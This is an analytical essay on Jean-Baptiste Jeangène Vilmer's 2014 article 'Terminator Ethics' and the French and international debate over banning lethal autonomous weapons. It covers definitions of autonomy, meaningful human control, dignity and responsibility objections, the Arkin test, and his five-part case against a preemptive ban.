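# Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer's "Terminator Ethics" and French arguments on banning killer robots

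## The killer-robot debate in France before the article, 2012 to 2014

"Terminator Ethics: faut-il interdire les 'robots tueurs'?" is an article by the French philosopher and jurist Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer on whether states should ban weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS, or SALA in French), and campaigners call them killer robots. The article appeared in the French journal *Politique étrangère* in December 2014, and the website of the journal *Ethics & International Affairs* published a slightly shortened English translation, *Terminator Ethics* (2015), on 23 March 2015. Jeangène Vilmer had taken a much harder line on the machines themselves in 2012, but in *Terminator Ethics* (2014) he argued that states should regulate them and not ban them in advance. He reasoned that no weapon operates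 wholly without human intervention, and that these ones raise moral and legal problems little different from those of other weapons.

### The terms of the dispute

Writers on the subject usually classify weapons by the human's role in the decision to fire. With a human in the loop, a person makes that decision. An armed drone, for example, launches its missile only when its crew, often thousands of kilometres away, pulls the trigger. With a human on the loop, the machine selects and engages targets itself, but a supervisor watches and can stop it, as with missile-defence systems. With a human out of the loop, the machine operates unsupervised. Jeangène Vilmer's example was the electronic jammer, which disrupts equipment and kills no one. Supervised weapons already kill, but by his account states accepted them only for defence, and only against objects such as incoming missiles. The open question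 was whether an unsupervised machine should be allowed to use lethal force.

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war, sets the requirements such a machine would have to meet. Distinction requires attackers to aim at combatants and military objectives and to spare civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires the attacker to do everything feasible to avoid harming civilians, including calling off an attack once the target turns out to be civilian. Recognising uniforms would be of little help to a machine in meeting these requirements, because civilians who take a direct part in the fighting lose protection and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering gain it.

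Just war theory, the older philosophical tradition, has two halves. *Jus ad bellum* covers when it is right to go to war, with criteria such as a just cause, a legitimate authority and the exhaustion of other means. *Jus in bello* covers how a war may be fought. Objections to killer robots fall under both. Some critics worry that governments would start wars more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers, which is a *jus ad bellum* concern. The objection that a robot could not tell civilians from combatants falls under *jus in bello*.

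The debate also draws on two families of moral theory. Deontologists, in the tradition of Kant, judge an act by whether it respects a duty or principle, whatever its results. Consequentialists, in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, judge it by its results for everyone affected. This difference affects what evidence could change someone's mind. If killer robots turn out to kill fewer civilians, people who opposed them because they expected too many civilian deaths should drop that objection, but people who hold that no machine should ever make the decision to kill would have no reason to drop theirs.

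### From a report to a meeting in Geneva

A small group of academics, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had been pressing for limits on killer robots since 2009, and in 2010 Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, drew attention to the subject. On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch (2012) and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic released the campaign's founding text, a 50-page report calling for a treaty to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Such weapons did not yet exist, but many experts expected them within 20 to 30 years. Human Rights Watch wanted to act first because states would find the technology harder to give up once they had invested in it.

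Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* argued partly on legal grounds that robots would be unable to distinguish soldiers from civilians adequately, or to judge whether civilian harm outweighed a military advantage. The organisation also worried about losing restraints outside the law, because a machine feels no compassion for its victims and an autocrat could turn it on his own people without fear that it would refuse. If a robot killed unlawfully, a court would struggle to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer responsible, and the law would lose some of its deterrent effect. The international-relations blog Duck of Minerva credited the report with usefully clarifying a debate that had conflated autonomous weapons with drones. The report separated them by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop.

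Things then moved quickly. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, started work in April 2013. The next month Christof Heyns, Alston's successor at the UN, submitted a report to the Human Rights Council in which, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, he called for national moratoria. (The English version of Jeangène Vilmer's article has Heyns calling for a "ban" in 2013. The French original has the correct word, moratorium, which is a suspension and leaves the final decision open.)

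On 30 May 2013 France proposed moving the subject to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which states restrict arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The CCW deals with the law of war, whereas the Human Rights Council also deals with police use of force. CCW members decide by consensus, so a few states can delay a result. Jeangène Vilmer noted in *Diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2016) that campaigners had come to suspect some governments of wanting to keep the matter there for that reason. In November 2013, 117 states parties agreed to a meeting of experts. France chaired the meeting, which took place in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014 and was attended by 87 states and 18 experts.

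Jeangène Vilmer sat in the French delegation at that meeting and again in 2015 and 2016. He taught the ethics and law of war at Sciences Po in Paris and worked for the foreign ministry's policy planning staff, the CAPS. He later directed IRSEM, the strategic research institute at the École militaire, and joined the defence ministry's ethics committee. He wrote the 2014 article in his own name, and a footnote to the French text states that his views do not commit any institution. The author's note in that version mentions his Sciences Po post and his books but not the ministry or the delegation. The English version carries a disclaimer naming the foreign ministry. These ties do not make the article a statement of French policy, but they are relevant because he had helped to represent the state that convened the talks he was describing.

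### The first paper, December 2012

The CAPS published Jeangène Vilmer's earlier view in *Robots létaux autonomes* (2012), which he signed as a researcher at McGill University's law faculty. The paper came out a month after the Human Rights Watch report, which it cites. The question was already a practical one for his French readers, because an army planning objective of November 2011 envisaged using autonomous robots by 2035.

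He described two camps, one that wanted to regulate lethal robots and one that wanted to ban them. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech in the first camp, had won a three-year grant from the US Army's research office in 2006 to develop an artificial conscience for such robots. He afterwards said that with enough money he could produce "ethical" ones in 10 or 20 years. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, who co-founded the robot arms control committee and wanted a ban, thought this naive, as did Wendell Wallach of Yale.

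Jeangène Vilmer granted that the machines had some advantages. A robot has no instinct for self-preservation, so it has no reason to use excessive force to save itself. It does not take revenge, unlike the US Marines who killed 24 Iraqi civilians at Haditha in 2005 after an attack on their convoy. It can also see in the dark and film the soldiers around it, who may behave better as a result.

However, he sided with the sceptics on the central question. Nobody can turn moral judgment or common sense into an algorithm, now or in the future, he wrote, and people who believe in an ethical robot are guilty of "naive positivism". In his view, they are roboticists, not lawyers, and mistake the law of war for a set of unambiguous rules that a programmer could code. For example, a program that applies the principle of distinction by firing at combatants and sparing civilians fails as soon as a civilian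 "directly participates in hostilities", a phrase that the International Committee of the Red Cross needed a guide of about a hundred pages to explain. His argument rested on moral particularism, the view that people judge case by case and not by applying rules. Citing Antonio Damasio's work on emotion and reason, he also argued that people left without feelings by brain damage make poor moral judges, so a machine free of fear and hatred also lacks something that sound judgment needs.

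The argument is weaker than it sounds. Jurists have long disagreed about proportionality, so a programmer has no agreed answer to encode. But a frightened soldier has no agreed answer either, so the disagreement does not show that a machine must do worse. Jeangène Vilmer took up that comparison himself in 2014, and in doing so dropped the "nor tomorrow".

Responsibility troubled Jeangène Vilmer just as much. The robot is not an agent, so punishing or deterring it makes no sense. A commander is criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. But he cannot recall a fully autonomous robot at the last moment or punish it afterwards, so a conviction is unlikely. Blaming a programmer who forgot to write the code for surrender would be fair only if he had been negligent, and a court would still need proof of intent. Jeangène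 Vilmer concluded that there was no convincing answer for the moment and that only the first "crimes" by such robots would throw light on the matter, an uncomfortable conclusion because it means waiting for victims.

He also doubted that humans could keep control. Some defensive systems already reacted too fast for a person to intervene, and he expected future systems to be self-organising swarms, which are even harder to predict. Yet he did not support a ban. He argued that nobody can measure a technology's risks well enough to draft sensible limits before it is in use, and that commercial demand makes limits very hard to impose afterwards. He found fault with nearly all the restrictions he considered, and predicted that states would negotiate no new protocol until experience had proved one camp right. He still held these doubts about treaties in the 2014 article.

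### The quarrel over drones, 2013

The most prominent French argument of 2013 was about "hunter-killer" drones piloted remotely by humans. The philosopher Grégoire Chamayou's *Théorie du drone*, published that year by La Fabrique in Paris, opens with the recorded conversation of an American drone crew on 20 February 2010. From a base in Nevada, the crew watch three vehicles in Afghanistan, hope to spot weapons, dismiss a report of children, and help direct two helicopters to attack the convoy. Afterwards they see women and children among the survivors. Chamayou noted that no army yet had operational lethal autonomous robots. He argued that the drone removes all reciprocity from war because one side can kill without any risk of dying, which turns combat into a campaign of slaughter. He took his method from Simone Weil, who advised studying the means of violence before its stated ends, because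 the means shape what people do with them.

Jeangène Vilmer replied in *Idéologie du drone* (2013), a long review that the online journal *La Vie des idées* published on 4 December. He called Chamayou's book erudite and sometimes brilliant, but accused it of attacking the wrong target. In his view, Chamayou objected to the American policy of targeted killing, above all by the CIA in Pakistan, but blamed the aircraft. He compared this to titling a book about Russian cyberattacks *Theory of the Computer*. Jeangène Vilmer agreed with Chamayou's criticism of "signature strikes", in which the CIA fired at unidentified people because their behaviour looked suspicious, but he argued that in these strikes a precise weapon was being used imprecisely.

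Chamayou and Jeangène Vilmer also disagreed about what to compare the drone with. Chamayou compared its missile, which has a lethal radius of 15 to 20 metres, with a soldier's hand grenade, which has a radius of 3 metres. In the full English translation, *An Ideology of the Drone* (2014), Jeangène Vilmer answers that without drones the United States would have sent cruise missiles and bombers, not infantry, and that the Pakistani army's own offensives killed far more civilians. The geographer Derek Gregory, in *Ideology of the drone* (2013), on his blog Geographical Imaginations, thought this argument too simple. He pointed out that helicopters and ordinary aircraft carry the same missiles, and that American special forces had operated on the ground in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia.

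Gregory has a point, and Jeangène Vilmer's sharp distinction between a weapon and its use is also hard to reconcile with his own earlier work. In the 2012 paper he had invoked Heidegger to argue that treating technologies as neutral means is naive, since they also transform the ends people pursue. The review itself quotes the American theorist Michael Walzer, who accepted drone strikes under strict conditions but warned that with so good a technology "the criteria for using it are likely to be steadily relaxed". Walzer's warning is close to what Chamayou had learned from Weil.

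Jeangène Vilmer continued the quarrel in his writing on autonomous weapons. In *Quand la France armera ses drones*, a later case for arming France's Reaper drones, he named two confusions that he thought were distorting public debate. The "Chamayou syndrome" is confusing the armed drone with the CIA's use of it, and the "Terminator syndrome" is confusing it with an autonomous weapon. He had already criticized the second confusion in the 2014 article, which therefore begins with definitions.

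## The 2014 article on autonomy and on killing by machine

### What counts as autonomous

Jeangène Vilmer started from the British defence ministry's distinction between automatic and autonomous machines. An automatic machine follows fixed rules to carry out a set task in an environment its designers have defined in advance, so its behaviour is predictable. An autonomous machine works in a changing environment and decides for itself whether and when to act, which makes it harder to predict. By this standard, the Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980, and Israel's Iron Dome were automatic. He compared them to vending machines because the same signal always produces the same action.

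He thought the difference was one of degree, though. A weapon can aim and fire automatically but move autonomously, and only aiming and firing matter to this debate. It may also switch from remote control to supervised and then unsupervised operation. On this account, LAWS is a mode in which some weapons can operate, more than a separate kind of machine. This complicates drafting a ban, because an inspector could not tell by looking at a weapon which mode its owner would use in combat.

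Jeangène Vilmer defined a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as one that, once activated, can select and fire on targets without human intervention or supervision, while adapting to a changing environment. Some supporters of these weapons preferred no definition, hoping to delay the debate and protect their future interests. He thought they had miscalculated, because a vague term lets campaigners include weapons that armies already use. A narrow definition would keep armed drones, missiles and missile defences out of the debate.

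Jeangène Vilmer wanted to leave out supervised missile defences, but it is doubtful that the wording he endorsed does so. The US government, the UN special rapporteur and Human Rights Watch all used a shorter formula that does not mention supervision, and he treated it as a condensed version of his own. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018) pointed out in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* that the 2012 US directive containing this formula goes on to include weapons that a human supervises and can override. The directive's definition therefore covers supervised missile defences.

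Ganascia, a computer scientist who chaired the ethics committee of the French research agency CNRS, and his co-authors responded to a 2015 open letter in which AI researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. They found the letter's term "autonomous weapon" obscure, because people use it for a machine that reacts to a preset signal, for one that steers itself towards a target whose signature it has recognised, and for one that searches an area for a preset type of target. They proposed asking instead which functions a computer program performs and how it shares authority with an operator during a mission. Automated navigation has raised few questions. Automated target recognition is more sensitive, because the software of the time could match a tank or a radar to a database of signatures but could not assess what was around the target, such as civilians.

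They also identified what would be new. For centuries soldiers have aimed at particular things, but with these weapons someone sets a rule in advance, and whatever fits the rule becomes the target. This distinction is more useful than a dispute over labels, but it makes a narrow definition less valuable to Jeangène Vilmer, since some existing missiles already raise the same questions about recognition. Diplomats were tiring of the labels too. Writing in Ethics & International Affairs about the April 2016 Geneva meeting, he reported Canada's view that it was not useful "to debate the meaning of autonomy out of context", and thought many states shared it.

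### "Fully" autonomous, "meaningful" control

Jeangène Vilmer called the "fully" autonomous weapon a false problem. People design, program and deploy every weapon, so a weapon could be fully autonomous only if other machines had designed and programmed it, which he considered science fiction. He thought governments and manufacturers used the phrase as advertising. The British defence ministry had presented its Taranis prototype drone as fully autonomous without showing that it could choose targets unsupervised. BAE Systems and the Royal Air Force described the Brimstone missile the same way, although people set its targeting parameters and choose the area it searches. The Samsung sentry gun on the border between the two Koreas had an autonomous setting that its operators could turn off.

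He is right that people design these weapons, but that does not show that people control them during an attack. People design landmines too, and nobody thinks a landmine is under human control when it explodes. Campaigners who said "fully autonomous" generally meant that no human had a part in the attack after activation, which is close to his own definition of a LAWS. The English version of his article also calls out-of-the-loop weapons "fully autonomous", where the French has only "autonomous".

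He was more persuasive about how both sides exploited the word. Almost everyone opposes total autonomy, and he accused campaigners of using that agreement to attack all lesser degrees of autonomy. His evidence was a 2013 survey of American opinion by Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts. By his account, a majority of respondents were "firmly opposed" to totally autonomous lethal robots, and military respondents were among the most opposed. The Dutch peace organisation PAX cited the survey in its 2014 report *Deadly Decisions* but left out "totally" and wrote of opposition to autonomous robots.

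PAX should have kept the word. But the respondents probably did not take "totally autonomous" to mean a robot that other robots had designed. If they pictured a machine that picks its own targets and fires, they were objecting to roughly what Jeangène Vilmer calls a LAWS, and the omission distorts their answer less than he suggests. The omission would matter more if PAX used the figure against supervised weapons.

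Jeangène Vilmer argued that states did the opposite, defining LAWS as fully autonomous, observing that no army would want an uncontrollable weapon, and concluding that there was nothing to regulate. Japan's ambassador did something like this in Geneva on 13 May 2014. Three months earlier, a policy brief from the Peace Research Institute Oslo had warned campaigners that some states would support a ban but set the threshold of autonomy so high that the ban affected none of the robots they wished to deploy. The narrow kind of definition Jeangène Vilmer recommended invites the same tactic, and the French state later defined fully autonomous weapons as having no link to the chain of command.

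Campaigners responded by adopting a different standard, "meaningful human control" over each attack. Their usual example of inadequate control is an operator who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on. Meaningful control would require the operator to consider information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects of the strike. Many states disliked this standard because it could apply to weapons they already had. Existing official policies were looser. The United States required "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate", and Britain promised that its weapons would always be under human control but accepted that programming could count as control.

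Jeangène Vilmer told states not to worry about the concept of meaningful human control. It is vague, he wrote, like every concept in just war theory, and will produce rival interpretations, with "little chance" of the consensus a ban would need. In the French text, he gives it no chance. This was a reasonable forecast about diplomacy. When seventy states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the UN in October 2022, they still disagreed about what human control required, as Kevin Jon Heller (2023) noted in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

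However, vagueness is not a sufficient reason to reject the standard itself. Proportionality is just as vague and is still binding law, because a rule can have disputed borders and still have clear violations. The operator with the light is a clear violation, and he is no longer hypothetical. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, describe staff who use targeting systems such as the US military's Project Maven and can approve as many as 80 targets an hour. At that rate, a human still approves each target but has only 45 seconds to do so, which leaves little time for thought.

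### Does killing by machine violate dignity?

The deontological critics objected to killing by machine in itself. Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur, asked whether it might be "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill". The philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, most of the campaigning organisations and the Vatican answered that it was, usually because it violates human dignity. Jeangène Vilmer replied that they were begging the question, because they did not define dignity or explain how a machine violates it.

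Sparrow himself later granted much of this. In *Robots and Respect* (2016) he tried to supply the missing argument, starting from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war, whatever we do to an enemy must be aimed at him as a person. This requires a relationship between two people, and when a robot selects the target, one of them seems to be missing. But Sparrow saw that one could equally regard the robot as a tool, so that the relationship holds between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. The officer does not know who they will be, but neither does a missile officer who fires at a set of coordinates. Sparrow therefore gave up the claim that the relationship is necessarily absent.

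Sparrow then argued that the relationship, where it exists, is disrespectful. Nearly everyone considers mutilating an enemy's corpse a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though it causes the enemy no suffering. What counts as contempt depends partly on convention. Citing a public opinion survey, Sparrow wrote that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone expresses a profound disregard for the value of that person's life, and that this shared understanding is enough to justify a treaty. He admitted that the resulting case is "much weaker than critics might prefer".

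This answers the charge of begging the question, since it explains what the wrong is and why using these weapons is an instance of it. But the objection now depends on public opinion, and it would lose its force if people became used to military robots, as they have to bombers. The wording of surveys also becomes important, because revulsion against machines beyond all control would not support a ban on machines that remain under some control.

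Campaigners also appealed to the Martens clause, a passage in the preamble to a Hague convention of 1899, named after the Russian delegate who proposed it. It provides that where no treaty applies, civilians and combatants remain protected by principles drawn from custom, "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience". Jeangène Vilmer reads the clause as meaning that a new weapon is still subject to the law even if no treaty mentions it, and says that it certainly does not justify a ban. His reading is fair, but his conclusion about a ban does not follow from it. Although the clause prohibits nothing by itself, its reference to public conscience gives states a reason to adopt a ban if Sparrow is right about public feeling.

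The argument about agency is harder to answer. Jeangène Vilmer asked whether it matters morally if a human or a machine kills a lawful target, and whether the killer is the machine or the person who programmed it. The weapon is autonomous in the functional sense that it can manage the steps towards a goal someone has set, but not in Kant's sense of a will that can give itself its own law.

Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, developed this point at length. He argued that critics who object to a machine "deciding" to kill are treating it as a person, when it only applies targeting rules that people gave it. Attacking a category of targets is not new either. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range, and soldiers have long fired into an area on the presumption that whatever they hit there is a legitimate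 target. Heller also used existing weapons to answer claims that only humans can suffer from killing, put themselves at risk or kill with dignity. If those claims rule out autonomous weapons, he argued, they also rule out high-altitude bombers and most drone strikes.

Schwarz and Renic, who both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, replied that critics object to the machine taking over a role that used to require human judgment, whether or not it has a will. They argued that choosing a category of target in advance is different from deciding to kill in the moment, and that the difference grows as the categories become broader than "submarine". A soldier who fires at a suspected position does not know who is there but understands what it means to kill someone. They also complained that Heller trusted the technology too much. His evidence that machines can match people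 at recognising objects included a company's 94.78% accuracy in sorting photographs of consumer goods, which is weak evidence of how they would perform on a battlefield.

Heller called the objection to killing by machine an article of faith, and Schwarz and Renic said the same of the belief that machines will one day behave better than soldiers. But the argument about agency has a gap that does not depend on either belief. Even if the human is the killer and the robot only the means, one can still ask whether the means is acceptable. Sparrow made this point against people who say that a missile is the same missile whatever fires it. The law already prohibits some means of killing, even when the target may lawfully be killed.

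Brand (2023) argued for a firmer conclusion, that a ban should be categorical. In *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*, a summary of his own paper written while he was a doctoral student at Télécom Paris, he observed that Asaro and Sparrow base their objections on what machines currently lack, so better machines might overcome them. His own argument relies on the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard and holds that a moral duty binds everyone equally, whatever their position. A civilian who demands that a soldier spare her must accept that the soldier could make the same demand if their roles were reversed. Brand argued that a machine can never take part in such a reversal, because mortality does not concern it as it concerns us, and that no technical progress will change this. A machine therefore cannot be bound by the duties that govern war.

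But a rifle cannot exchange roles with a civilian either, so Brand's argument works only if the weapon replaces the soldier as a party to the relationship. Jeangène Vilmer and Heller deny that it does. If the party is instead the commander who launched the weapon, both sides are mortal and the relationship is still symmetrical. Brand expressed sympathy for the opposing view, since replacing even one combatant with a machine saves that combatant's life.

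Jeangène Vilmer put a question to Sparrow at a conference in Toronto on 28 March 2014. By his account, Sparrow's answer committed him to the absurd view that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which Sparrow did not justify, respected their victims' dignity more than any strike by a LAWS would, only because the bombers had human crews.

He documents this answer only in his own footnote. Sparrow was more careful in print. In a 2012 book chapter that Heller quotes, he reasoned that if a bombardier can have an interpersonal relationship with enemy combatants thousands of feet below, a person who orders the deployment of an autonomous weapon might have one too. That treats the two cases alike and does not rank the bomber higher. The Hiroshima example also depends on the premise that death by machine is always worse, regardless of the consequences. Someone can believe that killing by machine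 is wrong in one respect and still think that destroying a city is a far greater wrong because it kills tens of thousands of civilians. Hiroshima is a counterexample to the view that only the killer's identity matters, which few opponents of LAWS need to hold.

### The objections from consequences

Jeangène Vilmer considered it more reasonable to object to the weapons' likely effects. One such objection is that killing by machine turns the population against the force that uses it. He accepted that American drone strikes in Pakistan had caused particular indignation, but called the public's reaction to drones largely irrational, since a missile fired from a drone is no different from one fired from a piloted aircraft or a distant cruiser. This doesn't answer the objection, because an army trying to win over a population has to deal with the resentment it causes, whether or not the resentment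 is rational. He relied on this point himself later in the article, when he argued that armies would have little use for LAWS in cities.

Jeangène Vilmer had changed his mind about responsibility since 2012. He now wrote that establishing it would be more complicated but possible. The state that deployed the weapon could be liable, as could its designer, programmer, manufacturer or, under certain conditions, the commander. He did not explain how a court would overcome the problems of proof and intent that had troubled him before.

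Heller later supplied part of the explanation. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Orić case that prosecutors can establish a commander's authority over the perpetrators without naming them, as long as they belonged to a group under his control. A court could therefore convict a commander even if it never identified the programmer or operator to blame. This only helps when somebody committed a crime, however. If everyone acted carefully and the machine still killed the wrong people, only the state can be held responsible for the deaths, and no individual can be convicted.

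Jeangène Vilmer's weakest reply was to the worry that robots would make it easier to start a war, perhaps by letting governments send them without asking parliament. He answered that campaigners imagined robots replacing humans, while armies were integrating them into human units to help with certain missions. He argued that robotisation would reassign people, with "fewer troops on the ground, more in programming".

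But the objection requires only fewer troops on the ground. A government that expects fewer of its soldiers to die has less reason to avoid war, even if it still sends some, and the article itself lists lower risk to soldiers among the advantages of LAWS. Heller, who rejects nearly every other objection to these weapons, calls this one the most persuasive and thinks critics understate it. Military deaths reduce public support for a war in democracies, and experiments with two Western publics found that support also falls as the expected number of foreign civilian deaths rises. A weapon that spared both soldiers and civilians would therefore weaken both restraints on going to war.

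Blanchard and Taddeo (2022) gave better replies than Jeangène Vilmer did. *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, a paper from research that the British defence ministry sponsored, argued that nobody can calculate how a weapon will affect the number and severity of all future wars. It added that a leader who goes to war before exhausting the alternatives acts unjustly whatever weapons he has, so the fault lies with the leader. This second argument clarifies who is to blame, but it does not rule out an increase in wars, and the paper acknowledged that the feared scenarios might still happen.

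Heller and Sparrow observed that the objection applies to every weapon that protects the side using it, including drones and high-altitude bombers. Heller added that a ban would also expose soldiers defending their country, such as Ukraine's, to risks that machines could have taken instead. These are good reasons to doubt that the threshold argument justifies banning LAWS in particular. But they don't refute the prediction that LAWS would lead to more wars, and anyone who judges the weapons by their consequences, as Jeangène Vilmer thought more reasonable, has to count those wars among the harms.

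## The 2014 article against a preemptive ban, and its safeguards

### A human standard

The consequentialist objection Jeangène Vilmer took most seriously was that autonomous weapons would never be able to obey the law of war, a view held by Austria, Egypt, Mexico, Pakistan and the campaigners. He conceded that roboticists still exaggerated their ability to turn law into code, and that weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires knowledge of a strategic and political context that a machine does not have. In the French text, but not the English version, he also admitted that it was hard to imagine these weapons ever coping unless a human in constant contact fed them information, which would make them supervised weapons.

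Soldiers often break the law of war, and lawyers constantly argue about what it requires, so Jeangène Vilmer argued that opponents who want a machine that never errs are asking more of it than anyone asks of a soldier. He instead proposed what the American military ethicist George Lucas calls the "Arkin test", after Ronald Arkin. A robot passes, and an army may deploy it, once someone has shown that it respects the law of war at least as well as a human would in similar circumstances. Opinio Juris' *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012) had already raised the question of what "ethical Turing Test" a robot soldier would have to pass. As an illustration of the standard, Jeangène Vilmer quoted the international lawyer Marco Sassòli, who said that a machine must recognise the wounded "not like God would do, but like a human being would".

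In 2012, Jeangène Vilmer had denied that anyone could ever program moral judgment. That denial is irrelevant to the Arkin test, which measures only how the machine behaves. Lucas (2013) puts it more bluntly in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*: "We neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical". He wants them to be safe, reliable and programmed to comply with the law.

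Jeangène Vilmer suggested running the test by showing the machine videos of people's behaviour and comparing its classifications with those of humans. That could work for distinction, since the testers would know who in the video was wounded or surrendering. It is hard to see how it would work for proportionality, because the testers would have no agreed answer to compare with the machine's. Lucas's precepts require testers to set numerical benchmarks for human performance in advance, and the testers would also have to decide whether to base those benchmarks on a well-rested professional or a frightened conscript.

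Jeangène Vilmer concluded that if a robot passes the Arkin test, we are morally obliged to use it to assist or replace soldiers. He built on the philosopher Bradley Strawser's 2010 argument, made about remotely piloted aircraft, that an army should not expose its own people to unnecessary risk. Lucas restated this as the principle that, in a lawful and morally justified conflict, we owe soldiers every reduction in risk we can give them.

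Lucas's 2013 precepts are stricter than the Arkin test, which a robot passes if it merely equals a human. They make deployment obligatory only when the robot is expected to both reduce the risk to soldiers and comply better with the law. They also forbid an army to delegate the decision to attack solely to a machine "in the absence of human oversight". Jeangène Vilmer defines a LAWS as having no human supervision, so the precepts would bar the weapon he says we might be obliged to deploy.

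### How far this is just war reasoning

The 2014 article mentions just war theory by name only once, in the remark that the theory's concepts are all as vague as meaningful human control. But most of the article's tests come from *jus in bello*. The unnecessary-risk principle also depends on *jus ad bellum*, because it applies only if the conflict is justified, so an aggressor could not invoke it. This condition limits the duty less than it seems to, since nearly every government believes its own wars are just. By 2022 Jeangène Vilmer had explicitly placed the ethics of weapons within both halves of just war theory and called his own approach consequentialist.

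Just war theory is hard to reconcile with consequentialism, however. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, also defended killer robots, but they objected to justifying them by the total number of lives saved. They used an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Suppose that each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves the risk for everyone, which leaves 20 expected deaths. Another almost eliminates the risk for 19 million people but makes it five times greater for the remaining million, which leaves 11. The second policy saves more lives, but the million can fairly complain that they were put in more danger to make others safer. Enemy civilians could make the same complaint if a robot endangered them to protect its own side's soldiers.

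Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions. The robots must expose the other side's civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. The Arkin test guarantees neither. A robot as careful as a soldier leaves the risk to civilians in each attack unchanged, and if an army attacks more often because it risks fewer of its own soldiers, the total risk goes up. Simpson and Müller thought some robots would meet their conditions, but called it a "deep and difficult question" whether robots in general would be safer for civilians than human armies.

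### Machines without emotions

Defenders of LAWS argued that machines would obey the law better because they have no emotions. Jeangène Vilmer had listed advantages such as the absence of fear and vengefulness in 2012, and he now added that a robot does not fear prosecution and so has no reason to hide evidence. But he thought the argument could also be made against LAWS. A commander can still send out a robot in revenge, and a programmer can design one to commit war crimes. A soldier may refuse a criminal order out of compassion or a natural reluctance to kill, while a machine will carry it out.

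Strawser's principle underlies the duty to deploy, but he later argued, with Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins, that it would be wrong to deploy these weapons even if they made moral decisions as well as humans do, because a machine cannot act for the right reasons. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply, disputes that this rules the weapons out in principle. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) adds, more practically, that real soldiers do not always act for the right reasons either. A weapon that cannot act for a bad reason may be preferable to a soldier who will probably, but not certainly, act for a good one. Someone who judges weapons by their consequences, as Jeangène Vilmer does, will find this argument easy to accept.

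Human Rights Watch's point that soldiers can refuse an autocrat's orders is a bigger problem for Jeangène Vilmer, because refusals have practical effects. He answered that every weapon is open to misuse, and that nobody stopped building aircraft because terrorists can hijack them. He quoted Hugo Grotius, who wrote in 1625, while discussing wars to rescue another ruler's subjects, that the use wicked men make of a thing "does not always hinder it from being just in itself", since pirates sail the seas too. This is a good answer to anyone who would ban a weapon merely because criminals might use it. It does not answer Human Rights Watch, because a robot, unlike a sword, does not need somebody willing to wield it.

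### The case against a ban

Jeangène Vilmer's argument against a preemptive ban has five premises:

1. Antipersonnel mines had killed civilians in huge numbers and so proved themselves unlawful before states banned them in 1997. LAWS have proved nothing yet and do not violate IHL in advance.
2. The precautionary principle supports both sides. We have a duty not to develop dangerous technology, but also a duty to develop technology that could spare soldiers and civilians, and nobody can yet tell which duty applies.
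3. A treaty would bind only the states that signed it, and they could attach reservations. It would miss non-state groups, probably the greatest threat, and inspectors would struggle to verify compliance.
4. States would disobey a ban, and a treaty that states disobey damages the law.
5. The technology also has civilian uses, which a ban could harm.

The English version omits the third premise and weakens the fourth. It states that a ban "might not be respected", whereas the French version states that it would not be.

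The contrast with landmines is historically accurate, but it gives weak support for waiting. In 2012 Jeangène Vilmer himself observed that states let several million people die over decades before they banned mines. Campaigners can reply that this is why they want to act earlier. Sparrow also places the mine at the simplest end of a spectrum of autonomous weapons, because it "decides" when to explode based on input from a pressure sensor. Jeangène Vilmer would call a mine automatic rather than autonomous because it does not adapt to its surroundings. Still, mines are unlawful because they cannot tell a soldier's foot from a child's, and critics fear something similar from LAWS.

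Blinding lasers are a more serious difficulty, because states banned them in 1995 without waiting for battlefield casualties. Jeangène Vilmer acknowledged this precedent, calling such a ban exceptional but not unique, and never explained why LAWS are different. He could have argued that the effects of a blinding laser were known in advance, because it blinds people whenever it works as intended, whereas the effects of LAWS depend on where and how an army uses them. This distinction is reasonable, but it would replace his premise with the claim that the effects of LAWS are uncertain, and some critics consider this uncertainty a reason to ban them.

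In *Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2023), O'Connell argued that nobody can foresee what a learning weapon will do. A programmer might tell it to attack members of Islamic State, and it might learn to attack anti-government protesters in Iran, because the Iranian authorities also watch and detain the people they persecute and call them "terrorists". She concluded that the law must treat such weapons as potentially indiscriminate. Her argument is strong against weapons that keep learning after launch and can override their original limits, but it is weaker against a weapon whose software the army tests and then freezes, so it supports a narrower ban than the one she wants.

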